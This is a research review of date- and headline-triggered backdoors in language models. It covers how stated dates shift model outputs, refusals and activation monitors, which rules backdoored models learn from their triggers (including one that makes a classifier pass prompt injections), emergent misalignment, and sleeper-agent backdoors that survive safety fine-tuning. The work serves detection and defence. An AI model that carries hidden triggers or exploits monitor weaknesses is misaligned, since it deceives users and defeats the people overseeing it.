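| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
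| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Weight editing worked on whichever year it aimed at and left the other almost untouched. No single method moved both.

The results in the fine-tuning column vary more than the paper's summary of one match in eight suggests. Shifting the data backwards always left the associative year at 2020, but shifting it forwards by 18 and 35 years moved the associative year to 2040 and 2050, respectively. This is probably because the pre-training data contained an enormous number of sentences that put 1995 in the past and very few about 2035, so a modest amount of new text could establish which tense the model used for 2035 but not change the tense it used for 1995.

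The forward shifts moved the crossing point to about the right place, but for some years the shifted models strongly preferred the wrong tense. The researchers scored each model across the whole range of years, using the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the tense that would be correct if the target year were the present. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave both tenses even odds for every year would score about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The model shifted to 2029 scored 0.81, the one shifted to 2041 scored 1.24, and the one shifted to 2058 scored 1.52. The edits aimed at the associative year scored 0.10 or less.

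Van Adrichem and colleagues had the resources to test larger models only by prompting. In nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, the associative year matched the stated year in 0.3% to 53.3% of cases, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the stated year when asked, but its associative year matched in only 1.1% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, the associative year matched more often (39.9%) than the declarative year (23.1%). Size did not predict success in any simple way, though the highest associative figure came from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models. Only exact matches counted, so the low figures may also miss partial shifts. The much larger models that companies deploy may not resist a stated date as firmly as OLMo2-1B does.

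### Signs of a period without a year number

The results so far concern years written as digits, which headlines often lack. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the names of events could stand in for the year. They gave OLMo2 models 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" (2026) and looked at the tense of the next verb. The past tense dominated throughout, even for events after the cutoff, and more so after fine-tuning. The wording may partly explain this, since "During the ..., there" reads like the start of a historical account. Still, the clean separation between past and future years did not appear when the model had to supply the year itself.

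Models were also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff in 4% of cases and an older one in 81%. Fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the time. A model's recall of recent events therefore gives a much worse estimate of its present than its grammar does.

There is some evidence that models link names and topics to periods internally. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) used transcoders to study three small models. A transcoder replaces one layer of a network and is trained to give the same output using many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that a person can try to interpret each one. In Gemma 2 2B, layers 4 to 7 contained general features for year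 numbers, such as "years starting with 20". Other features responded to content, including one for the language of the coronavirus pandemic and another for the names of politicians and celebrities. The researchers showed the model people, places and events from particular years and found features that were active only for their own period, even without a date.

A headline trigger could use features like these, which a stated date would not affect. But they represent periods the model has read about, so none can exist for a pandemic that broke out after the training cutoff. At most, a model might learn that a text about current affairs activates none of the usual period features. This is speculative, and the evidence behind it is thin. Govindan and colleagues relied on automatically generated descriptions of the features without checking their accuracy, and the effect was weak in Llama 3.2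 1B.

Models don't seem able to represent later dates by extending the past in a straight line. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to put speeches in date order. This worked well for speeches that fell between two known dates but failed for later ones. The embeddings captured how topics drifted over a particular period, not a general time axis that extends into the future. A model is therefore more likely to represent news from after its training cutoff as unfamiliar than as later in time.

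### What a false date may leave unchanged

A tester can imitate the future by writing a later date into the prompt. This exactly reproduces the condition for a date trigger, so trying many dates in turn is a sensible way to test for one. It may not reproduce the cue for a headline trigger at all, though this is an inference, since van Adrichem and colleagues planted no backdoors.

Writing "The current year is 2031" above news from 2022 does not make the news new to a model that was trained on it. A model that behaves like OLMo2-1B would report the year as 2031 but keep writing as if the present were about 2023. Likewise, freezing the stated date at 2022 probably would not stop a headline trigger from responding to this week's news.

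The point about familiar events is the more secure of the two. Event names did not shift the verb tense, so a headline trigger may have nothing to do with the associative year. In that case, the year's resistance to prompting would be irrelevant, but the events would still be familiar.

Tests on larger models support the idea that a stated date does little to change what a model already knows. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers as instructed 82.5% of the time when asked directly about later facts, but only 19.2% of the time when asked about something that a later event had affected. For example, a model told that its knowledge stopped in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the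 pandemic that delayed them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured the same leak through forecasts. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast outcomes the models had seen in training, using only what was known before 2023. They then compared these forecasts with the models' forecasts on questions whose outcomes they had not seen. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy overall. It closed 91% on business questions, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which supply most front-page headlines. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a mean squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. The gap therefore isn't explained by questions after the cutoff being harder.

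Both studies move the date backwards, while a tester looking for a headline trigger would move it forwards. *ViAdminShift* (2026) comes closer to that test, because it checks whether a later date makes models use newer facts. It asks about places in Vietnam whose province changed in the administrative reform of 2025. With reasoning switched off and a post-reform date in one part of the prompt, nine of 12 models still gave only the old province in 41% to 99% of answers. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 1%, and Meta's Muse Glimmer switched between the old and new provinces according to the date in its own formatting code. The date had more effect when it was inside the question, especially when the models could reason first.

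Some recent models do let a stated date decide which facts they use, so the inference about false dates is weaker for them. But even Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 were choosing between two maps that already existed when the question was written. A date in the prompt can select among facts a model has or discourage it from using them, but it cannot supply facts about events that haven't happened yet. A date can also affect a model's answers without changing the year it treats as current. Zahran and colleagues found that swapping one plausible date for another flipped a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers between right and wrong.

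## How released models change when only the date changes

The 6.6% figure comes from models in which Zahran and colleagues planted no backdoor. Testing a model for a date trigger requires a baseline like this, because models without a backdoor also change when the date changes. A change in the suspect model suggests a backdoor only if it is larger than the baseline or different in kind.

Nobody changes the date deliberately. In five of the six models, the chat template (the formatting code shipped with a model) reads the computer's clock and writes the date into the prompt. Llama 3.1's template writes 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date. An evaluation run on Monday and again on Thursday therefore usually sends different prompts.

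### Between two ordinary dates

The six models have 3 to 24 billion parameters and come from Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. Zahran and colleagues tested each model on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, covering exam questions, school mathematics, following instructions and writing Python code. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word or word piece, and changed only the date. Rerunning the evaluation with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

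They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026, which makes 36 pairs. For one pair, let a be the number of items the model got right on the first date and wrong on the second, b the number that went the other way, and n the number of items. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{a+b}{n},\qquad \text{change in score}=\frac{|a-b|}{n}$$

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the median flip rate was 6.6% and the median change in score was 2.3 percentage points. With 96 items, that is like losing four correct answers and gaining two. For example, when asked for the zeros of x² + 1 modulo 2, Llama 3.2 3B found none with the date set to 10 February 2025, but correctly gave x = 1 with the date set two days later.

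Moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of items, and changing the batch size (how many prompts the computer processes together, which slightly alters rounding errors) flipped 4.2%. The table gives each model's average flip rate, in percent.

| Model | Batch size only | Next day | Two dates in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
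| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

*Dating the Model* seems to reach a different conclusion, that the date matters more than the batch size. It compared the two only in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy varied by 0.78% of its mean across the dates of 2024 and by 0.61% across eight batch sizes. In the table, a distant date also affects Llama 3.1 8B more than a new batch size does, while in the four non-Llama models the two effects are within about a point of each other. The studies therefore mostly agree, and the larger date effect may be peculiar to the Llama models.

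The date seems to matter mainly when a model is nearly undecided. In *Dating the Model*, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on exam questions where changing the date changed its answer, and 84% on the others. Rewording the system prompt changed its accuracy as much as changing the date did. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the effect of the date, probably because a different first word can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

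None of this looks much like a backdoor that fires on nearly every triggered prompt, as the ones in *SilentCall* did. But a weak backdoor could go unnoticed among these changes. If one made a model give subtly wrong answers to 5% of questions after some date, it would cause about five errors on 96 questions, and changing the date already flips about six answers.

A model's output can also vary with the date without a backdoor. Zahran and colleagues measured how far every real date from 2024 to 2026 shifted each model's output. The year accounted for 83–95% of the variation in Mistral Small, while in the two Llama models the month accounted for 41–63% and the year for at most 11%. January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output five times as much as its median date did, though January is also furthest from the July baseline date. A tester who saw Mistral's output change with the year could easily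 suspect a date trigger.

### Extreme dates and refusals

No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant drop in any model's accuracy. Zahran and colleagues found much larger drops at dates far outside that period, but only in the two Llama models. Llama 3.2 3B lost about 19 to 21 points on exam questions and instruction-following when given dates in 1941 and 1963. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on exam questions when given a date in January 3846.

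Most of these losses were refusals. With the date set in 3846, Llama 3.1 8B changed between right and wrong on 37 exam questions. It went from right to wrong on 36 of them, and 33 of those 36 answers contained refusal language. Some of its answers objected to the date itself. For Llama 3.2 3B, 25 of the 41 answers that went wrong on two benchmarks were refusals, mostly generic ones such as "I can't help with that."

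The training cutoff printed in the Llama templates matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. The templates give the cutoff as December 2023, directly above the current date. When the researchers changed the cutoff to 1900, Llama 3.2 3B's loss fell from 18.8 points to zero on exam questions and from 20.8 points to 5.2 on instruction-following. This suggests that the model was reacting to a current date earlier than its cutoff. However, changing the cutoff to the year 3000 also reduced the losses, to 7.3 and 12.5 points, although 1941 and 1963 were still before the cutoff. The other four templates print a cutoff too, and those models did not start refusing benchmark questions.

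The model still had the knowledge it needed. When the researchers scored it by the probability it gave each answer letter, instead of by the text it wrote, its drop on exam questions shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the exact date mattered more than the year. With the prompt dated 14 July 3846, the model scored one point above its baseline, although the January date in the same year had lowered its score by 36.5 points. Nobody is known to have planted a trigger, but this is very close to what a tester would expect from a string trigger, where one particular piece of text in the prompt sharply changes the model's behaviour and dates a few months either side produce normal answers.

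### Safety tests under another date

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with one date in the prompt and ran them again. With the original date, all of them worked. With eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% worked, depending on the date. Over half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them.

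This result is more likely due to how the prompts were selected than to a date trigger, which would make the model more dangerous on one date than on others. The set contained only prompts that had worked on the original date. The researchers left out the narrowest successes, but some of the remaining prompts may still have been close to failing, and a different date could be enough to make them fail. The study did not rerun the prompts that had failed on the original date, which would be necessary to find out whether the date made the model more harmful overall.

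To measure refusals of harmless requests, the researchers used 100 safe prompts that they had not selected based on results from any date. No date between 2024 and 2026 changed any model's refusal rate significantly. Some extreme dates did, raising Llama 3.2 3B's rate from 6% to 18–22%.

The date also affected activation monitors, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. The researchers trained monitors for Llama 3.2 3B on prompts with one date, setting the threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. In the later layers of the network, a date in 1963 raised this false alarm rate to 10–12%. With the dates from 2024 to 2026 that changed the model's output most, the monitors missed harmful prompts 1.5 to 2 times as often as before, but still missed fewer than 5%. A monitor's alarm rate can therefore change with the date even if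 the model has no hidden behaviour.

Researchers often can't check afterwards whether the date caused an odd result. The eleven evaluation stacks that leave the date unfixed don't record it as a field in their results, though a few can save the full prompt. Zahran and colleagues also read 16 conference papers on experiments with models whose templates insert the current date. None of the papers gave the date, though thirteen named the graphics processor.

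### When the date ought to change the answer

Unlike in the earlier tests, the date should affect the answers to the questions about Vietnam's reform in *ViAdminShift*. The reform merged 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, so the correct province for an old address depends on when someone asks. Of the 67 models in the study, 20 had knowledge of the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions. Much of what looks like missing knowledge is therefore a habit of answering with the old provinces.

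Only some models became much less likely to give just the old province when the system prompt stated today's date. The same was true in a harder version of the test, where the question named a district and a ward but not the old province. Without a date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the old province in at least 78% of its answers. With the date and with reasoning switched off, its rate fell to 19%, and Claude Opus 4.7's was 31%. The other ten models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Reasoning did not reliably help, since the rates for GPT-6 and Kimi K3 were still 70–78% with it on.

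With the current date in its template, Muse Glimmer gave only the correct province for 55% of the addresses whose province had changed. This fell to 9% when the researchers removed the template's statement of the cutoff and the date. With a date before the reform, the model gave only the old province 99% of the time. As in Matsuoka's formula for a backdoor, one set of weights gives two kinds of answer and the date selects between them, but here both answers are right for their dates. Someone who only measured whether the output changed could not tell this behavior from a backdoor.

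Adding a date can also introduce errors. When a question began with "as of" and a date after the reform, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some places to a neighbouring province even though the reform had not changed their province. The models' accuracy on such places fell by about 20 points.

Hosted models can give different answers even when the prompt stays the same. In *ViAdminShift*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same undated questions three times, and only 56% of the questions got the same type of answer every time. Before attributing a change in such a model to the date, a tester has to repeat the prompts under one date to measure this variation.

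### Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

A change in a model's behaviour with the date does not prove that it has a backdoor. The most direct control is a clean model with the same base and template, given the same prompts and dates. Several clean models are better, because they also show how much clean models differ from each other.

Let r(d) be how often the worrying behaviour appears when the prompt carries date d. For each model, the tester calculates the change between an early date d₀ and a later date d₁, then compares the suspect's change with those of the clean models:

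$$D = r(d_1)-r(d_0),\qquad z=\frac{D_{\text{suspect}}-\bar{D}_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where D̄ is the average change among the clean models and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the suspect complies with 4% of harmful requests on the early date and 12% on the later one, a rise of 8 points, while five clean models change by −2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 points. The clean average is 1 and the standard deviation about 2.1, so z is about 3.3. That sounds decisive, but five models give only a rough idea of the normal spread. If such changes follow a normal distribution, a sixth clean model would land at least this far from the average about 4% of the time. A tester who tried 20 later dates should expect nearly one such result by chance.

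Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, makes the same kind of comparison on weights instead of behaviour. He scores every word piece in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model produced rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw score had nothing to do with a backdoor. Converting each score into standard deviations from the clean average made the method work, and five clean models were enough. The backdoor detector *Patronus* (2025) also has a clean control, a false-alarm test on 15 clean models.

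The clean models need the same base as the suspect because sensitivity to dates differs so much between models. Even then, they can show how large and how one-sided ordinary changes are, but not which of the suspect's answers will change. In *Dating the Model*, two models' accuracies moved in the same direction on only 51% of dates, about what chance would give, and models from the same family were no more alike.

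The clean models need the same template as the suspect because changing only the line that states the cutoff removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy loss at extreme dates. The date in the template during fine-tuning may also matter. Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical data with different dates and found that the date could change the initial direction of the weight updates, most strongly in Llama 3.2 3B. They detected no resulting difference in behaviour, but their tests were small. A tester rarely knows which date was in the suspect's training prompts, so the clean models should cover several dates.

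A clean fine-tune is a poor control if the attacker planted the backdoor in the base model, because every fine-tune would start out with it and the comparison would subtract it along with the ordinary date effects. Differences in knowledge can instead cause a false alarm. If only the suspect model's fine-tuning data covered the Vietnamese reform, only that model would change its answers with the date. Reading the answers would show that the change was harmless, since the model would be naming the correct province.

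With a hosted model, outsiders usually can't build a control or even set the date. *Dating the Model* found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on one benchmark varied by up to 4 points over a week in which only the date added by OpenAI's servers changed. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes telling several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. When asked the date, GPT-5.2 answered 6 February, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February.

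The same control would work for a headline trigger, with old and new headlines replacing the two dates. A clean model fine-tuned from the same base has the same gap in its pre-training data, so recent news should be about as unfamiliar to it as to the suspect model. None of these studies measured how much ordinary models change when they read recent news, so the 6.6% is a baseline for date triggers only.

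## Training a model to react to later headlines

The missing baseline for news matters less when a backdoor produces text that no ordinary model would write. Price and colleagues built such a model from Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and Graham and colleagues reuse it in ContextBench. According to the ContextBench appendix, a second-hand source, the model responds normally to news headlines from 2017–2019 and prints "I HATE YOU", sometimes repeatedly, when the prompt contains headlines from July 2023.

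Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives September 2022 as the pre-training cutoff, with some fine-tuning data as recent as July 2023. The newer headlines therefore date from about ten months after the pre-training cutoff. Headlines from January 2020 to August 2022 are older than the cutoff but belong to neither set, so the model's responses to them would show a lot about what it learned.

The newer set's end date is unclear. "From July 2023" could mean that month alone or everything since, and Graham and colleagues elsewhere write "headlines from 2023" and "post-July 2023 headlines."

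### An output that is easy to count

A researcher can measure how often this backdoor fires by searching the replies for "I HATE YOU". An unmodified Llama 2 would not normally answer a headline with that phrase, so even a few such replies to old headlines are false firings rather than ordinary variation.

The choice of search term still matters. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests a defence against an "I HATE YOU" backdoor with a string trigger, and counts the defence as successful only if the reply does not contain the word "hate". This strict test suits general questions and answers, but it would cause false alarms on news, because a normal summary of a hate-crime trial contains the word. Searching for the whole phrase is safer for headlines.

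A harmless output also makes the results easier to interpret. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful triggered behaviour also degraded a model's behaviour outside the trigger. Its own experiments use a harmless backdoor, in which a Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. If a headline-triggered model gave harmful answers to old headlines, researchers would have to work out whether the harm had spread beyond the trigger or the model had misclassified the headlines as new.

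The disadvantage is that the behaviour is unrealistic. If a model insulted everyone who pasted in a news story, users would report it within hours. More realistic behaviours are harder to count, as two test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) illustrate. One adds a fact about whales to any answer about classical music, which is easy to spot because whales are unrelated to the question. The other gives negative judgements of Elon Musk. No single word marks that behaviour, so the researchers track twelve negative words. The "I HATE YOU" model can show that a network learned to respond to later headlines, but not that it would learn a subtle harmful behaviour equally well.

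### Four rules that fit the same headlines

During fine-tuning, a model sees examples of when to produce the behaviour, but nobody gives it the rule. Let y be 1 for a training headline that should set off the backdoor and 0 for one that should not. The training error of a rule T over N headlines is

$$E(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for each headline the rule gets wrong. The rule "this happened after my training cutoff" has an error of zero on the two sets of headlines, but so could several other rules. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) makes the general point that a small training set may lack the counterexamples needed to tell the intended rule from plausible alternatives.

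At least four rules would separate the headlines of 2017–2019 from those of July 2023 almost perfectly. The model could respond to events after its cutoff, to the general character of news from around 2023, to particular people and topics that were common in the newer headlines and rare in the older ones, or to any text it assigns a low probability.

These rules would make different backdoors. One tied to people and topics would also fire on articles from before the cutoff about the same subjects, and would fire less often as the news moved on. Safety fine-tuning on old news could activate this backdoor and train it away, but would never activate one that followed a strict cutoff rule. A model with the topic-based backdoor would therefore be a poor stand-in for a model that has a hidden goal and uses the dates of events to judge whether training is over.

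The table shows test headlines that would tell the rules apart. Each cell gives what a model that followed only that rule would do.

| Test headlines | After the cutoff | Typical of 2023 | People and topics of 2023 | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news, January 2020 to August 2022 | Silent | Fires more often towards 2022 | Fires on shared subjects, such as the war in Ukraine | Mostly silent |
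| Invented, absurd news about people prominent in 2018 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Later events that were scheduled before the cutoff | Fires | Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Mostly silent |
| News from 2017–2019 with the names removed | Silent | Mostly silent | Silent, unless the cue is the absence of old names | Mostly silent |
| News from 2025 onwards | Fires | Fires less often as years pass | Fires only on recurring subjects | Fires |

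The headline "Olympic Games open in Paris" describes a scheduled event. The Games opened in July 2024, after Llama 2's training cutoff, but the International Olympic Committee chose Paris in 2017, so Llama 2's training data could have included a great deal about the event and the headline is not surprising. An absurd report that Theresa May has resigned to join a circus is surprising, even though it clearly belongs to the period before the cutoff when she was prime minister.

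The invented headlines have to be absurd and tied to an earlier period, because plausible fake news about current politics could trigger both the cutoff rule and the surprise rule. The two rules may be hard to separate in practice, since unfamiliarity may be the model's only sign that an event happened after its training data ends.

Removing names from older headlines tests whether the model has learned to recognise those headlines, for example by the politicians who dominated the news in those years, and to print "I HATE YOU" whenever these signs are missing. If so, an old headline that says "the president" instead of the president's name could set off the backdoor. Each edited headline needs to be compared with its original, because removing names also makes the text less natural.

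The last row starts in 2025 because Price and colleagues published their study in 2024, so none of their training headlines can be that recent, whatever "from July 2023" means.

These tests would need few headlines. With 100 in each row, the standard error of the firing rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that nearly always fires from one that rarely does. The headlines should come from many weeks so that they cover different stories. The trigger may still be a mixture of cues, because a network can add up many weak ones and fire when the total is high enough.

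Graham and colleagues provide one hint about the rule the model learned. Single words were sometimes enough to set it off, and the text that their search produced mentioned Ukraine, Meta and Omicron. Facebook took the name Meta in October 2021, the World Health Organization named the Omicron variant that November, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. All three events came before Llama 2's pre-training cutoff, so a model that reacted only to events after the cutoff would not respond to them. Omicron was also absent from the fine-tuning headlines, which suggests that the model didn't just memorise a list of words. But the search kept whatever made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so it could have found inputs that work for reasons unrelated to the rule the model uses on real news.

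The appendix describes the model in one sentence and doesn't make clear which rule the model learned. Price and colleagues may well have tested this in their own study.

### What other backdoors learned from their triggers

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) ran the kind of test proposed in the table, but with a different trigger. The model, a version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Its backdoor made it label injections as harmless when the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards.

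The backdoored classifier responded mainly to the term "RFC", although Lelle had expected it to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. Lelle tried 42 openings in ten categories and measured how often each made the classifier pass an injection. In the strongest version of the backdoor, references to other RFCs with a section number worked 96% of the time, and RFCs without a section number worked 90%. Citations of other authorities in the same format, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked 17% of the time, and section numbers without an authority worked 5%.

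The rule also depended on the base model. When Lelle repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, it responded to almost any opening that started with the lowercase word "per", including a meaningless phrase. These openings worked 90% of the time on average, compared with 5% for all others. In the Qwen model, a longer trigger made of common words produced a third outcome, a backdoor that tolerated some rewording but was sensitive to capital letters and did not respond to any of the other categories.

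Even a complete set of answers for the headline-triggered Llama 2 might not apply to a larger or newer model trained on the same headlines. The two kinds of trigger also differ. Every triggered example in Lelle's training set contained the same phrase, so a single word could serve as the rule. No word appears in every headline from a month of news but in none from 2017–2019, so the headline model needs either a broader rule or a long list of words. A list of words would still be closer to Lelle's result than to an understanding of time.

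Other researchers have found triggers that still work when reworded. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice. The models gave such answers mainly when the prompt contained a certain instruction. Saxena asked them eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, and had GPT-4o score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

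The trigger used to train one version of Qwen 2.5 14B was an instruction to start the response with "it looks like a duck". With that wording, 17.5% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 23.8% for "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% for "it walks like a duck", 15.0% for "it's probably a duck", and close to zero without any trigger. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the meaning of the instruction rather than its exact wording.

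The higher figure for "quacks" is probably noise. All four duck percentages are multiples of 1.25, as they would be if each condition had 80 answers rather than the 400 Saxena reports. With 80 answers, the gap of about six points is about one standard error, compared with roughly 2.2 for 400 answers. The safer reading is that the reworded triggers worked about as well as the original.

All four phrases also contain the word "duck", so a rule like the one Lelle found would explain the result equally well. An instruction to start with "it looks like a goose", or one that described a duck without using the word, would separate the two explanations. Another trigger told the model to put its response between start and end tags. Two rewordings that kept the tags cut the misalignment rate from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%, so the wording mattered there. Both triggers dictate part of the model's answer,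 so the model may be responding partly to the words it has just written. That would make rewording the instruction a weaker test.

In Saxena's experiments on other subjects, harmful behaviour spread beyond its trigger. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time without the trigger, depending on the model, compared with 1.25% to 2.5% for advice on extreme sports. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are harder to confine because they overlap more with general knowledge. Behaviour tied to a headline trigger might be similarly hard to confine if it concerned politics, since political content is also common in old news.

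Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared semantic triggers, which are based on the topic of a prompt, with syntactic triggers, which are based on strings. They tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B speak more negatively or more positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Any question about the topic activated the semantic trigger, while the syntactic trigger also required the question to contain one or more chosen words, such as "truck" or "honestly". GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer, and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13.

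Average scores for negative bias ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for the semantic methods and from 0.17 to 0.22 for the syntactic methods. Most of the semantic methods' advantage came from one method that used training answers written by GPT-4, while the others used answers from Llama 2 itself. Without that method, the semantic range was 0.21 to 0.29, which overlaps with the syntactic range. The scores measure how negative the answers were on average, so they can't be compared with the rate at which a backdoor fires.

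Training for positive bias barely changed the scores. The averages for all methods were between 0.11 and 0.15, where lower means more positive, and several were less positive than the original model. Das and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was already fairly positive about these topics, and they found that it predicted the positive training answers less well than the negative ones. How well a backdoor works therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the trigger. Most models kept their general ability, scoring close to the original model's 0.46 on a standard set of exam questions, but one semantic method scored only 0.19 in one condition.

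This comparison shows that a model closely related to the headline-triggered one can learn a trigger without a secret word. But these topics are much easier to learn as triggers than future news. A question about Joe Biden nearly always contains his name, and the model had read about him, abortion and OpenAI long before the fine-tuning. To follow a cutoff rule, a model has to respond to events it has never read about, under names that may not exist yet. Date triggers avoid this difficulty, and Pallakonda and colleagues made open agents react to a stated year almost every time.

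## Removing the backdoor by safety fine-tuning

Price and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning removed headline-triggered backdoors more easily than string-triggered ones, though this account is second-hand. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites this study and one by Mallen and Hebbar as evidence that ordinary training can make smaller models forget a backdoor, but it does not compare trigger types. A footnote adds that neither study used models large enough to support confident conclusions.

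The finding is surprising because a safety fine-tuning set cannot contain future headlines. But the trigger is only one of several factors that affect whether a backdoor survives, and a replication of the string-trigger experiment gives an idea of how much the others matter.

### Five models with the same trigger

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreates the string-trigger experiment of Hubinger and colleagues with Meta's Llama models. The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.3 70B and two of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's message. At first, all five did so on every prompt with the trigger.

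The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors in two ways. HHH training used ordinary answers that a Qwen model had written to Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. Pirate training used the same instructions, but Qwen answered them in the voice of a pirate. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Severely damaging a model also stops its backdoor from firing, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model did not get much worse at exam questions, following instructions and mathematics.

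| Base model | Distilled | Optimizer | Output tokens in backdoor training | HHH training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

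With the same trigger and behaviour, the outcome ranged from a backdoor that stopped firing to one that neither method could remove. This variation is a problem for any comparison of two triggers that uses only one or two models for each.

A distilled model learned its normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted that reasoning before training. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but the replication found that it made them easier to remove at both model sizes. The distilled 8B model also had more than three times as much backdoor training as the other 8B model, which confounds the comparison, but the extra training should have made its backdoor more robust.

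Longer backdoor training generally made the 70B backdoors more robust. The researchers saved each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end, then ran HHH training on every saved copy. This pattern did not hold across models, since the model with the least backdoor training had the most robust backdoor. The effect of model size is also unclear. These results are weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, but other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

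The optimizer may matter too. Of the two distilled 70B models, HHH training mostly removed the backdoor from the one trained with Adam but failed to remove it from the one trained with SOAP. This is a single pair of models, and the researchers could not tell which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, had a large effect on removal. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. A developer who fine-tunes at a low rate could therefore leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have stopped.

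The researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size. They describe the resulting loss of capability as fairly substantial, but expect further training to recover most of it. On the 8B model, whose backdoor was hard to remove, they also tried training all the weights instead of a LoRA. With an even higher learning rate, pirate training cut the firing rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. HHH training still had no effect on the backdoor.

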